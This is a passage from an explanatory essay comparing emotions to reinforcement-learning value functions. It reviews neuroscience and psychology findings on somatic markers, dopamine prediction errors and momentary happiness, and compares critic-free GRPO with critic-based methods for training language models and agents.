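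A second analysis tested the more basic claim that healthy people respond more before bad decks than before good ones. Only eight studies had suitable data, and their pooled effect was r = .10, or 1% of the variance. Two of them, both by Wagar and Dixon with 12 students each, reported very large effects of .73 and .77. The other six ranged from −.06 to .22. Without those two, the weighted average falls to about .08. The results also suggested publication bias, meaning that small studies that found nothing may have stayed unpublished.

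Simonovic and colleagues found further problems with the studies' methods. None of the 20 studies reported calculating how many participants it needed. Only four reported a standard procedure for measuring skin conductance, and half had changed the card game or described it too briefly. Most measured the response over the five seconds before a choice, but some used up to ten. The review's abstract says that five of the studies didn't measure anticipatory responses, but its discussion says that all of them did.

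In *Decision Making Profile of Positive and Negative Anticipatory Skin Conductance Responders* (2019), Merchán-Clavellino, Salguero-Alcañiz and colleagues let 29 students take as long as they liked over each choice. The 15 with stronger skin conductance responses before bad decks scored +12 on average, and the other 14 scored about −2. When the researchers fitted learning models to the choices to explain this gap, one method indicated that the groups differed in their sensitivity to the size of wins and losses, but two others showed no difference. The researchers had also formed the groups from responses during the game itself, so good play could have produced the stronger responses instead of the other way round.

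### When the brain receives less from the body

People whose brains get less feedback from their bodies provide a more direct test. If choice depends on that feedback, they should play like the ventromedial patients.

In 2001 North and O'Carroll gave the gambling task to people with spinal cord injuries. An injury high in the spinal cord blocks sensation from most of the body and disrupts the brain's control of sweating and blood vessels below the injury. The injured players still did about as well as uninjured people.

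The players still had some bodily feedback. The vagus nerve carries signals from the heart and gut to the brain without passing through the spinal cord, hormones still travel in the blood, and the face and its muscles remain connected to the brain. The result counts against the idea that choice requires feedback from the *whole* body, but a marker carried from the heart or gut could still have guided their choices.

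Research on pure autonomic failure fills part of this gap. In this rare disease, the nerves that regulate heart rate, blood pressure and sweating degenerate, so a frightening or exciting event produces little of the usual bodily reaction for the vagus nerve to signal to the brain. In 2004, Heims and colleagues found that patients with this disease did no worse than healthy people in the gambling task.

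The ventromedial patients in the 1996 experiment have working sweat glands and respond after a loss, but still play badly. Patients with autonomic failure can hardly produce a bodily response, yet they play normally, so the absence of a response can't be sufficient to cause poor play.

Damasio could answer that the "as if" loop, which bypasses the body, still worked. The patients with autonomic failure fell ill as adults, after decades of normal bodily reactions that their brains could have learned to imitate. But they had never seen the four decks before, so their brains would have had to link the imitated states to the decks during the game, with almost no help from the body. People who had lacked bodily reactions from birth would be a better test of this answer. The groups in both studies were also small enough to miss a modest effect, and a correlation of .22 suggests only a modest one.

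### Sensing one's own heartbeat

Healthy people differ in how well they sense their bodies, and researchers have asked whether those who sense them well also make better decisions. In the most common test, people count their heartbeats for a short period without taking their pulse, and researchers compare the count with a recording of their heartbeat. Someone who counts 45 of 60 beats is off by a quarter and scores 0.75.

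Werner and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who sensed their own heartbeat accurately chose more often from the good decks in the gambling task. In a 2010 experiment with a different card game, Dunn and colleagues found that sensing the heartbeat accurately strengthened the link between people's bodily responses and their choices. This improved the choices of people whose bodily responses favoured the good decks and worsened the choices of those whose responses favoured the bad ones.

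We would expect this pattern if people use bodily responses as evidence. Following a signal closely helps only when the signal is right. Likewise, a learner that relies on a critic with bad value estimates does worse than one that ignores it.

In 2016 Kandasamy and colleagues found some evidence outside the laboratory too, when they tested 18 traders on a London trading floor. The traders detected their heartbeats better than a comparison group did, and those who detected them more accurately made more money and had lasted longer in the job. They seem to be the opposite of Elliot, who lost his savings after he lost his feelings. But the sample was tiny, and being calm or physically fit might separately improve both heartbeat detection and trading.

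The heartbeat test is also questionable. A person who knows that their heart beats about 70 times a minute can score well by estimating the time, without feeling a single beat. When Desmedt and colleagues told people in 2018 to count only the beats they felt, scores fell sharply. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Desmedt's group found little relation between counting scores and anxiety, depression or difficulty in identifying one's own feelings. Some of the apparent link between sensing the body and choosing well may therefore come from a general ability to estimate quantities, which would also help in a card game.

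### Through the body or within the brain

Most of these studies test whether a value signal travels through the body, but Sutskever's suggestion doesn't require it to. An emotion could act as a value estimate entirely within the brain, with sweating and a faster heartbeat as side effects.

Rolls argues that the brain would have little reason to route the signal through the body. The body can respond to a bad deck only after the brain has evaluated it, so the response can't be the source of the evaluation. Sending the result out to the heart and skin and reading it back would add delay and noise. In his account of Damasio's theory, the body might still be useful for combining many separate rewards and punishers into a single state that the brain can read. That would provide the common currency that a learner with many outputs needs. Sweating would be a poor currency, however, because it increases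 with both hope and dread.

Maia and McClelland point out that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex sends signals to the centres that control bodily responses and also directly to the striatum, a deeper region involved in selecting actions, so it could influence choices without going through the body. Damage to the parts of the striatum that receive these signals impairs reversal learning, just as ventromedial damage does. In animals, one part of the amygdala controls bodily and reflex responses and another supports learned actions, and researchers have disrupted each function without disrupting the other. Similarly, a large ventromedial injury could remove both functions even if neither depends on the other.

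The "as if" loop is harder to separate from an ordinary value signal because both stay within the brain, but only the "as if" loop involves the areas that map the body. Patients with damage to those areas choose erratically, which gives Damasio some support. Patients with autonomic failure still have those areas, so their normal play is evidence against the body loop but not against the "as if" loop.

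## Brain recordings and experiments that track feelings

A value signal in the brain might not affect the skin or heartbeat, but neuroscientists can look for it by recording from neurons. The best-known result from these recordings concerns the prediction error. Recordings can't show what an animal feels, so other researchers have asked people to rate their happiness while they win and lose money.

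### Dopamine and prediction error

Neurons in the midbrain release the chemical messenger dopamine in many other parts of the brain. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice if it touched a lever when a small light came on.

At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the light triggered the burst and the juice no longer did. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its normal rate when the juice would have come. The drop came more than a second after the light, with no other signal in between, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when to expect the juice.

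The prediction error δ changes in the same way. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and the wait is too short for discounting to matter. Before training, the monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. After training, the light raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, producing an error of 1. The error is then 1 − 1 = 0 when the juice arrives, or 0 − 1 = −1 if the juice doesn't come. A value estimate would stay high from the light until the juice, and a reward signal would respond to every drop, expected or not.

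The neurons responded alike to juice and to a morsel of apple, as we would expect if they use the common currency that Broekens thinks an animal needs. But a puff of air on the hand or salt water in the mouth did not cause a burst, and very few neurons responded to cues that predicted something unpleasant. We can therefore learn more from the recordings about pleasant surprises and disappointments than about fear.

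According to Schultz and colleagues, the dopamine signal changes the connections between neurons so that the next prediction is better, and it also influences which action the animal chooses. Animals learn more slowly to press a bar for food when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors, which fits the first claim. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* supports the second with evidence from animals that lick a spout in anticipation of a reward.

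### Value signals in the cortex

A brain needs value estimates to compute prediction errors. The review *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* lists value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex (just above the eyes), the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the striatum, and in parietal and motor areas. In a 2006 experiment, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad offered monkeys different amounts of two juices. Some orbitofrontal neurons fired according to how much an offer was worth to the monkey, wherever the offer appeared on the screen.

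The patients with frontal-lobe damage had lost tissue in or near two of these regions. Value signals are so widespread in the brain that it isn't surprising some patients lost the values of card decks but kept those of hand movements. The recordings support the claim that brains hold value estimates, which Sutskever's suggestion depends on, but they don't show that those estimates are emotions.

### Neurons with different discount factors

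In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine neurons differ in their discount factors, whereas the textbook learner has a single one. They taught eight mice that four smells predicted water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds, and analysed the responses of 50 neurons. Some neurons responded strongly only to the smell that meant the shortest wait, while in others the response declined gradually as the wait grew longer. The average discount factor was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At 0.56, water 9.375 seconds away is worth 0.4% of its full value, compared with 37% at 0.9.

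Several discount factors help because a single value estimate can't separate the size of a reward from its timing. With a factor of 0.9 per second, a reward of 1 in one second and a reward of 1.37 in four seconds are both worth 0.9. A second estimate with a factor of 0.5 distinguishes them, because it values the first at 0.5 and the second at about 0.09. Masset and colleagues used the neurons' responses to a smell to work out when the water was due.

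They also recorded 43 of the neurons in a second task, in which the mice moved along a virtual track towards a reward. The neurons' discount factors in the two tasks were correlated (r = 0.45), which suggests that the time horizon depends partly on the neuron and not only on the task. In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that the horizon also depends on where in the striatum the dopamine is released. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, argue that the usual account, in which animals learn only an average of future reward from these neurons, leaves out useful information about the range of outcomes.

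Having more than one discount factor matters for long tasks because discounting can make distant rewards count for almost nothing. A reward a thousand steps away keeps only about 0.004% of its value with a factor of 0.99 per step, but about 37% with 0.999. A learner with both could use one estimate for quick feedback and the other for distant results. In Masset's simulations, learners with several discount factors did better than learners with one on small tasks designed to bring out the difference. In one task, the learner had to report the timing of a reward before it had fully learned the reward's value.

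However, the simulated track had only 15 positions, and the mice always waited less than ten seconds for water. Both tasks covered much shorter horizons than Sutskever's thousand steps or a career. The neurons' discount factors were also uncorrelated with how the mice's licking changed with the delay, so it isn't clear how the brain combines the different horizons to produce behaviour.

### The dispute about dopamine

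The main challenge to the prediction-error account is a theory called ANCCR. A prediction-error learner starts from a cue and estimates what reward will follow, whereas in ANCCR the animal starts from a reward and looks back for its cause. According to the summary of the theory in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, dopamine conveys a causal association instead of a prediction error.

The two theories differ on how fast animals should learn. In a standard prediction-error model with a fixed step size, learning depends on how many times the cue and reward are paired. If one mouse gets 60 pairings in an hour and another gets six, a step size of 0.1 would bring the first mouse's estimate to 99.8% of the reward's value (1 − 0.9⁶⁰) and the second's to only 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn about the same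 amount in both cases, because they learn more from each pairing when rewards are further apart. A prediction-error model could reproduce this if its step size grew with the gap between rewards, but the basic theory doesn't require this.

It is also unclear whether dopamine adds value to cues at all. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers artificially activated dopamine neurons while rats were learning. The rats learned what followed each cue, even when what followed had no value, but the cues themselves did not become valuable to them. This suggests that dopamine helps an animal build a model of its surroundings, which it could then use to recalculate values, as the salt-deprived rats did.

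Defenders of the prediction-error account have replied with evidence about the brain's wiring. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, researchers stimulated neurons in part of the striatum that project to the dopamine neurons. The dopamine neurons responded as though they were computing γV(now) − V(a moment ago), with γ below 1. Long stimulation provides the clearest test. With γ at 0.9, a value estimate that stays at 1 gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 at every step, and one that stays at 2 gives −0.2. The dopamine response did settle below its normal level, and lower still when the stimulation was more frequent.

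The behavioural evidence is still in dispute. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weakened a learned cue more when they came without a cue than when they had their own. Prediction-error learning would produce this result, because uncued rewards raise the expected value of the time between cues, so the learned cue signals a smaller increase in expected reward. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, which favours ANCCR, counters that animals may treat all cues for the same reward as alike, in which case giving the extra rewards their own cue would protect the original association.

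The circuit evidence shows that a brain can compute a prediction error, but it doesn't show that animals learn only from such errors. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* lists about two dozen monkey studies that found the error pattern, so the pattern is well established even if the theory behind it is incomplete. This dispute doesn't affect the experiments on human feelings, because researchers calculate the errors in those experiments from the payoffs in a game, not from dopamine.

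### An equation for happiness

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people to make 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a cursor to show how happy they were at that moment, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. On average, the participants' money grew from £20 to £28.51, while their happiness went from 60 to 54, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

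The following equation described the ratings best:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

Each Σ sums over the trials j, from the first to the current one, t. CR is the certain reward if the person chose it, and 0 if they gambled. EV is the average payoff of the chosen gamble, and RPE is the prediction error when the gamble's result appears. Both are 0 if the person took the certain reward. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each kind of event matters, and w₀ is the person's baseline. Here γ is a forgetting factor, which reduces the influence of past events, rather than a discount factor.

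For example, a person might have a baseline of 50 and a γ of 0.6, with each pound adding 5 points as a certain reward, 4 as an expected value and 8 as a prediction error. These weights are invented but follow the pattern in the results.

| Trial | Choice and result | Total won | Effect of this trial | Left over from earlier | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes a certain £1 | £1 | 5 | 0 | 55 |
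| 2 | Gambles on £2 or nothing, wins £2 | £3 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 65 |
| 3 | Same gamble, wins nothing | £3 | 4 − 8 = −4 | 0.6 × 15 = 9 | 55 |

In the second trial, the gamble is worth £1 on average, so winning £2 is £1 better than expected. In the third, winning nothing is £1 worse than expected, and the person becomes 10 points less happy despite losing no money. If the third gamble had been between nothing and losing £2, its average would have been −£1, and getting nothing would have been £1 better than expected. The trial's effect would have been −4 + 8 = +4, and happiness would have been 63.

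On average, the equation explained 47% of the variation in each person's ratings. The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so an event's influence fell to about 8% of its original level after five trials. A person's total winnings explained no variation beyond what the last ten trials explained.

People might still have been rating their success in the game instead of how they felt. To test this, Rutledge and colleagues had 22 people play with their current earnings always on display. If people were rating their success, their ratings should have followed their earnings, but the equation's weights showed the same pattern as before. The researchers also put a shorter version of the game, with 30 choices and 12 ratings, into a free smartphone app. The 18,420 people who played it were anonymous and unpaid, so they had little reason to please an experimenter. When the researchers divided them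 into 92 groups of 200, all three weights were positive in every group, and prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values in all but one group.

The equation fits new people less well. Using weights from the 26 people in the scanner, it explained a median of at least 23% of the variation in the other experiments. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues later repeated the study, registering their plans in advance, in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021). FORRT, a group that tracks replications, records in its entry on *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* that the results were mostly confirmed.

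### Why the ratings favour prediction error

The most informative result comes from an experiment with 21 people in which Rutledge and colleagues never revealed the results of half of the gambles, so they could separate the effect of an expectation before the result from its effect afterwards. Before the result, a better gamble made people happier. Once they knew the result, a higher expectation made them less happy with the same payoff. If happiness follows prediction errors, a higher expectation has to reduce it at this point, because the same payoff then produces a lower prediction error. If happiness followed reward alone, the expectation should have made no difference by then, and if it followed the value estimate, there is no obvious reason for a higher expectation to reduce it.

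The equation explained a median of 43% of the variation in this experiment, slightly more than the 39% explained by a version that used the gamble's payoff instead of the prediction error.

People were happier after choosing a good gamble even if they never learned how it turned out, which also gives the value reading some support. In the exam example, a confident student would likewise enjoy the wait. But choosing a good gamble also raises the person's prospects, and that rise is itself a prediction error. The game can't separate value from prediction error well, because every round offered much the same prospects as the last. A better test would compare people whose prospects stay good for a long time with people whose prospects stay poor.

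Reported happiness resembles a fading average of recent prediction errors more than any single error. In the three-step task, the error of −0.72 at the blunder was gone one step later. With a forgetting factor of 0.61, the feeling would be −0.72, then −0.44, then −0.27, which is closer to how a disappointment feels.

Real exam results show the same pattern. *Balancing Prediction and Surprise* describes a study of university students receiving their end-of-semester marks. Their feelings depended more on how far their mark was above or below what they expected than on the mark itself. A student who expects 70 and gets 80 should tend to be happier than one who expects 90 and gets 80. Marks matter more to students than small gambles do, so this finding answers the concern that the happiness equation applies only to games.

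Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, tested whether happiness follows errors about the chance of a reward or errors about its size. In their game, the size of a reward was unrelated to the chance of getting it, so players could learn only about the chances. If a player thinks that an option wins 70% of the time, a win is an error of +0.3 about that chance and a loss is an error of −0.7, whatever the size of the reward. Players' happiness followed these errors and not errors about the size of the reward, but their choices depended on both the chance and the size. Feelings thus seem to be linked to the errors that improve predictions, though they can't alone determine choice.

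*Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors With Major Depression* found that the momentary mood of people with depression still rose and fell with expectations and prediction errors. Their symptoms were correlated with the baseline, w₀, which the events of the game don't change. Broekens's tentative idea that mood is the value estimate could explain a low baseline, but so could many other things, and the equation doesn't show where the baseline comes from.

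### Mood as momentum

Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose that mood represents whether rewards have recently been getting better or worse, and that it changes how good the next reward seems. Their example is an animal that feeds from many fruit trees. When rain makes all the trees bear more fruit, an animal unaffected by mood has to discover this separately at each tree. An animal whose mood improves after the first few pleasant surprises overrates the fruit at the next tree, so it raises its expectations faster.

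A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose the animal expects 10 fruits from each tree, every tree now gives 14, and the step size is 0.5. Without mood, the first visit to any tree raises the expectation for that tree to 12. Now suppose mood starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new prediction error, and the fruit seems better by f times the mood, with f = 0.5.

- At the first tree, the error is 4, the expectation rises to 12 and mood rises to 2.
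- At the second, 14 fruits seem like 15. The error is 5, the expectation rises to 12.5 and mood to 3.5.
- At the third, 14 fruits seem like 15.75, and the expectation rises to about 12.9.

The bias brings each estimate closer to the truth than unbiased learning would. It helps only if changes at one tree predict changes at the others, and only if it is moderate. With f = 1, the expectation for the fourth tree rises to 15, which is more than the tree gives, and disappointment will follow once the good mood fades. Eldar and colleagues suggest that such a cycle could contribute to bipolar disorder. *Parameters as Trait Indicators* discusses f as a possible measure of how stable a person's moods are.

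On this theory, a mood is caused by prediction errors but acts as a modulator, so it combines two of the four readings. The theory also conflicts with Broekens's suggestion that mood is a value estimate. If mood is a value estimate, a person whose prospects are excellent but haven't changed for years should be in a good mood, whereas the momentum theory predicts a neutral one. Eldar and colleagues point out that happiness returns to its usual level even after a lottery win, which favours momentum. On the other hand, the baseline mood of people with depression appears to last much longer than a run of bad surprises in a game.

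### Whether feelings change learning

Most of these results are correlations, so a prediction error could improve a person's estimates and separately make them happy, without the happiness contributing to learning. Brain scans don't settle whether happiness contributes. In Rutledge's experiment, activity in the ventral striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, followed the same events that predicted happiness. But a statistical test found no significant evidence that this activity carried the effect of those events on happiness. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that this may be because their game required no learning. When people considered how happy they were, activity in the right anterior insula, an area involved in sensing the body, correlated with their ratings.

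An experiment with a drug that boosts dopamine comes closer to showing a cause. According to *A link between age, affect, and predictions?*, the drug made happiness depend more on prediction errors. Eldar and colleagues describe the result more narrowly, saying that the drug increased happiness from particular types of reward. Under either description, the experiment shows that dopamine affects feelings but doesn't show that feelings affect learning.

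Eldar and Niv tested the second effect by changing people's moods. Participants learned by trial and error which slot machines paid best, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then learned about a new set of machines that paid about as often as the first. Finally, they chose between machines from the two sets. Among people who described themselves as emotionally unstable, those who won on the wheel preferred the machines they had played afterwards, and those who lost preferred the machines they had played before. In these people, the result of the wheel also changed how strongly the striatum responded to rewards.

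This is the best evidence here that a feeling can alter learned values, because the wheel had nothing to do with the machines. But Eldar and colleagues report the effect only for less emotionally stable people, and the groups were small, with 28 people in each for the choices and 13 in each for the brain scans. Besides improving a person's mood, winning $7 might also make them more alert or more inclined to think they are lucky that day.

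*What is in the feedback?* reports that people put into a sad mood before a learning task learned as well as those put into a happy or neutral mood. This is not necessarily evidence against a mood bias. If a mood made every reward seem a little worse, it would lower the value of all the options in a task, and the best one would still rank highest. Eldar and Niv could detect the bias only because their participants compared machines they had learned about in different moods.

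Studies of students' grades give some reason to doubt that feelings are themselves the learning signal. *Balancing Prediction and Surprise* describes a study in which bad surprises affected students' feelings more than good ones did. If feelings drove learning, students should also revise their expectations more after a disappointment. *Neurocognitive biases from the lab to real life* (Vandendriessche and Palminteri, 2023) discusses a study by Villano and colleagues in which students were instead more likely to revise their grade expectations after a good surprise. People may feel a disappointment strongly and still explain it away.

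Feelings might also affect a choice without first changing what a person has learned. *Emotion prediction errors guide socially adaptive behaviour* (Heffner, Son and FeldmanHall, 2021) studied people who could punish or forgive someone who had treated them unfairly over money. Participants rated how they expected to feel and then how they did feel, and the difference was called an emotion prediction error. Across four studies with 1,016 people, these errors influenced the decision to punish more strongly than errors in predicting the money did. People with significant symptoms of depression used emotion prediction errors less, but used errors about money normally.

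In an emotion prediction error, the feeling is the outcome a person predicts, so emotion is more like a reward than like the error itself. These errors also explain why people punish unfair partners, which financial gain can't, because punishing usually loses the punisher money. But Heffner and colleagues measured participants' feelings without changing them independently of the offers, so judging an offer unfair could have caused both the anger and the punishment.

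## Training experiments with learned value functions in AI

Researchers can estimate roughly what a learned value function contributes by training the same AI model once with a critic and once without, then comparing the results. They can't do the same with healthy people, whose value estimates can't be switched off. Such comparisons test Sutskever's forecast that value functions will make reinforcement learning more efficient, though they can't show what emotions are.

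### One score for every step

The best-known way to train a language model without a critic is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem several times, and a checker scores each finished attempt. GRPO then gives each attempt an *advantage*, which measures how much better it went than expected:

advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

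Training makes the steps of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. Every step of an attempt receives the same number. In a language model, a step is usually one token, which is a word or part of a word. If a failed attempt sets up the problem correctly and goes wrong at token 3,000, the 2,999 sound tokens before the mistake also get −1. Every token in a successful attempt gets +1, including those spent on an approach that didn't help.

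Repetition corrects much of this. If all four attempts began with the same correct step, that step would receive +1, −1, −1 and +1, which add up to zero. A mistake that occurs only in failed attempts would receive −1 each time. GRPO can therefore find the mistake eventually, as the learner with only final scores did in the three-step task, but it needs many attempts.

When training compares each attempt's score with the average for its group, a model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because every score equals the average. *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes* (2026) treats this as a central problem for long tasks, where early attempts often fail before they get near the goal. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, about 44% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no success (0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44). Some of those failed attempts may have been sound until the last few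 steps.

The problem is worse for agents, which are models that act over many turns, such as by running a command, reading the output and choosing the next command. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, a typical reasoning problem involves 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in a single turn, while an agent's task involves 100,000 to a million tokens over 10 to 100 turns or more. If the whole task gets one pass-or-fail score, choosing the right software tool gets the same credit as formatting the output, even though the choice of tool may decide whether the agent succeeds. The survey estimates that with 100 turns and one such score, the signal about each action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise than in a single-turn problem.

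### What a critic adds

A critic estimates the chance of success at each point, so training can compare the estimates before and after a step. Suppose a four-step attempt includes a mistake at the third step and fails, with a final score of 0. The critic's estimate starts at 0.5, and there is no discounting.

| Step | Estimate before → after | Prediction error | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
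|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sound | 0.5 → 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
| 2. Sound | 0.6 → 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.23 | −0.6 |
| 3. Mistake | 0.7 → 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.65 | −0.7 |
| 4. Final answer | 0.1 → score of 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

GRPO would give all four steps the same negative number. The last three columns come from a formula called generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the prediction errors from a step onwards and gives later errors less weight:

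A = δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

Here δ₁ is the step's own prediction error, δ₂ is the next error, and γ is the discount factor. The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later errors get. With λ = 0, each step gets only its own prediction error, so the sound steps get credit and the mistake gets the blame. With λ = 1, the errors add up to the final score minus the estimate before the step. The critic then provides only a baseline, so the sound steps again share the blame for the failure.

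A low λ can mislead training when the critic is wrong. Suppose the critic had overrated the position after the mistake at 0.9. With λ = 0, the mistake would get +0.2 and training would encourage it. With λ = 1, it would still get −0.7, which is the real score minus the critic's estimate from before the mistake.

The credit GRPO assigns has high *variance*, meaning that it depends heavily on luck, but averaging over more attempts reduces the effect of luck. An inaccurate critic adds *bias*, an error in a consistent direction, which more attempts don't remove unless they also improve the critic.

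### From backgammon to language models

Some of the best-known successes in reinforcement learning relied on learned value functions. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing against itself. It used prediction errors to correct its estimate of who would win and came close to the level of the best human players. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined a policy network with a value network that estimated the winner from the current position.

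Both programs used their value estimates to choose moves. Language-model developers have mostly given the critic a smaller role. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, uses a critic to calculate advantages and limits how much the policy can change in one update. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) note in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that developers relied mainly on PPO when they first trained language models on human feedback. The finished model can write its answers without the critic. Experiments with PPO can therefore show whether a critic speeds up learning, but they can't show what someone like E.V.R. lacks when making a decision.

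### Why DeepSeek did without a critic

DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with GRPO, and its paper on R1 led Patel to doubt that a critic could learn the value of a half-finished attempt.

That value is still meaningful when a model backtracks. If a model recovers from a certain wrong idea in 60% of attempts, the value just after that idea is 0.6. But it is hard for a critic to estimate this number from text it has never seen. Sutskever replied that the objection showed a lack of faith in deep learning. He was betting that a large enough or well enough trained network could learn to make this estimate. DeepSeek's more immediate question was whether a critic was worth adding when GRPO already worked. It decided against one, and according to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely abandoned critics after R1, citing lower memory use, simpler software and unreliable value estimates.

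DeepSeek's paper on R1 also reports problems with process reward models, which grade each step of a solution. The company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct, and it worried that the model would learn to exploit the grader. Process reward models had done well in the narrower role of picking the best of many candidate solutions. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one on human judgements of individual steps in maths solutions. It picked a correct solution for 78% of a set of test problems, more than a reward model trained only on final answers did.

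A process reward model and a value function can score the same step differently. Restating the question is correct but brings the solution no closer, and a wrong guess may do little harm if the model always checks its guesses. A process reward model that grades correctness would score the restatement high and the guess low, whereas a value function's estimate would hardly change after either step. Patel suggested in the interview that a language model acting as a judge might count as a value function. It would count only if it estimated the chance of eventual success rather than how good the work looks so far.

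### Finding and repairing the faults

In *VinePPO*, Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how well PPO's critics judged partial solutions. They estimated the value of a partial solution directly, by having the model continue from it several times and counting how often it reached the right answer. If six of ten continuations succeed, the value is about 0.6. By these estimates, PPO's critics were barely better than chance at picking the best of several possible next steps. When the researchers replaced the critic with these estimates, the models did better on maths problems than with ordinary PPO.

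The critics were as unreliable as DeepSeek feared, but accurate value estimates still improved training. *SAPO* (2026), which proposes its own method, points out that replacing a critic with counts requires the model to generate many extra continuations. A critic can also use what it learned in one position to judge another, while a count applies only to the position where it was made. Counting also requires trying several continuations from the same position, and an agent can't go back to do that after an action such as sending an email.

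Other researchers tried to fix the critic. Yufeng Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that PPO collapsed on long chains of reasoning because the critic started training with poor estimates and the usual settings gave the final score almost no influence on early steps. With λ = 0.95, the final score has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% for a token 100 tokens before the end, and practically none at 1,000. The training signal for early tokens therefore depends almost entirely on the critic's intermediate estimates. Their method, VC-PPO, trains the critic in advance and has it learn from the actual final score, while the policy can still use a lower λ.

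VAPO, a later method from an overlapping team, also adjusts λ to the length of the attempt:

λ = 1 − 1/(α × length)

With α = 1.5, the final score has a weight of about 0.51 at the first token of any long attempt. With α = 0.1, the weight is only 0.000045, so training relies almost completely on the critic. The VAPO paper reports a score of 60.4 on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. This is more than ten points above the published results of critic-free training on the same base model. VAPO also changed several other parts of the training, so the critic doesn't account for the whole difference.

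### Critics for agents

Later work has moved from maths problems to agents. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a method called SAO, which makes one attempt at each problem and uses a critic. They compared it with a version of GRPO that had the same safeguard against unstable updates. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the original model scored 23.0%, the GRPO-trained model 27.0% and the SAO-trained model 29.8%. On AIME 2025, using a programming tool, SAO scored 97.3% and GRPO 93.5%. SAO was also about four points ahead on three other maths tests.

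Better credit assignment is only one possible reason SAO outperformed GRPO. GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, and by then the model has changed, so the group's faster attempts are out of date. SAO can use each attempt as soon as it ends. Hou and colleagues also tested a version that made single attempts but replaced the critic with the average of each problem's last eight scores. It performed much worse than SAO, which suggests that the critic itself helped.

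To keep the critic accurate, Hou and colleagues updated it twice for each policy update, froze some of its layers to keep it stable, and trained it in advance on a large amount of data. Unmodified versions of VAPO and GRPO both collapsed quickly in their training set-up. *Li²SAO* (2026), which builds on Hou and colleagues' method, identifies the errors of a critic not trained in advance as its central challenge. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the bias of value estimates on long tasks as a reason to avoid critics, but it also criticises GRPO for failing to separate critical actions from irrelevant ones.

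A critic can also fail because it estimates value over steps of the wrong size. In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared critics that estimate value before every token with critics that estimate it once per turn, before the agent writes its response. Their method, VETTA, takes the overall credit for a response from the turn estimate, then uses the token estimates to shift credit among the tokens within that response. They tested the methods on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks.

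| Method | Critic | Sokoban, sparse reward | Sokoban, dense reward | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 28.7% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| GiGPO | None | 63.8% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| PPO, token by token | Yes | 35.4% | 29.2% | 40.6% |
| PPO, turn by turn | Yes | 78.1% | 78.7% | 50.7% |
| VETTA | Yes | 84.9% | 80.7% | 52.2% |

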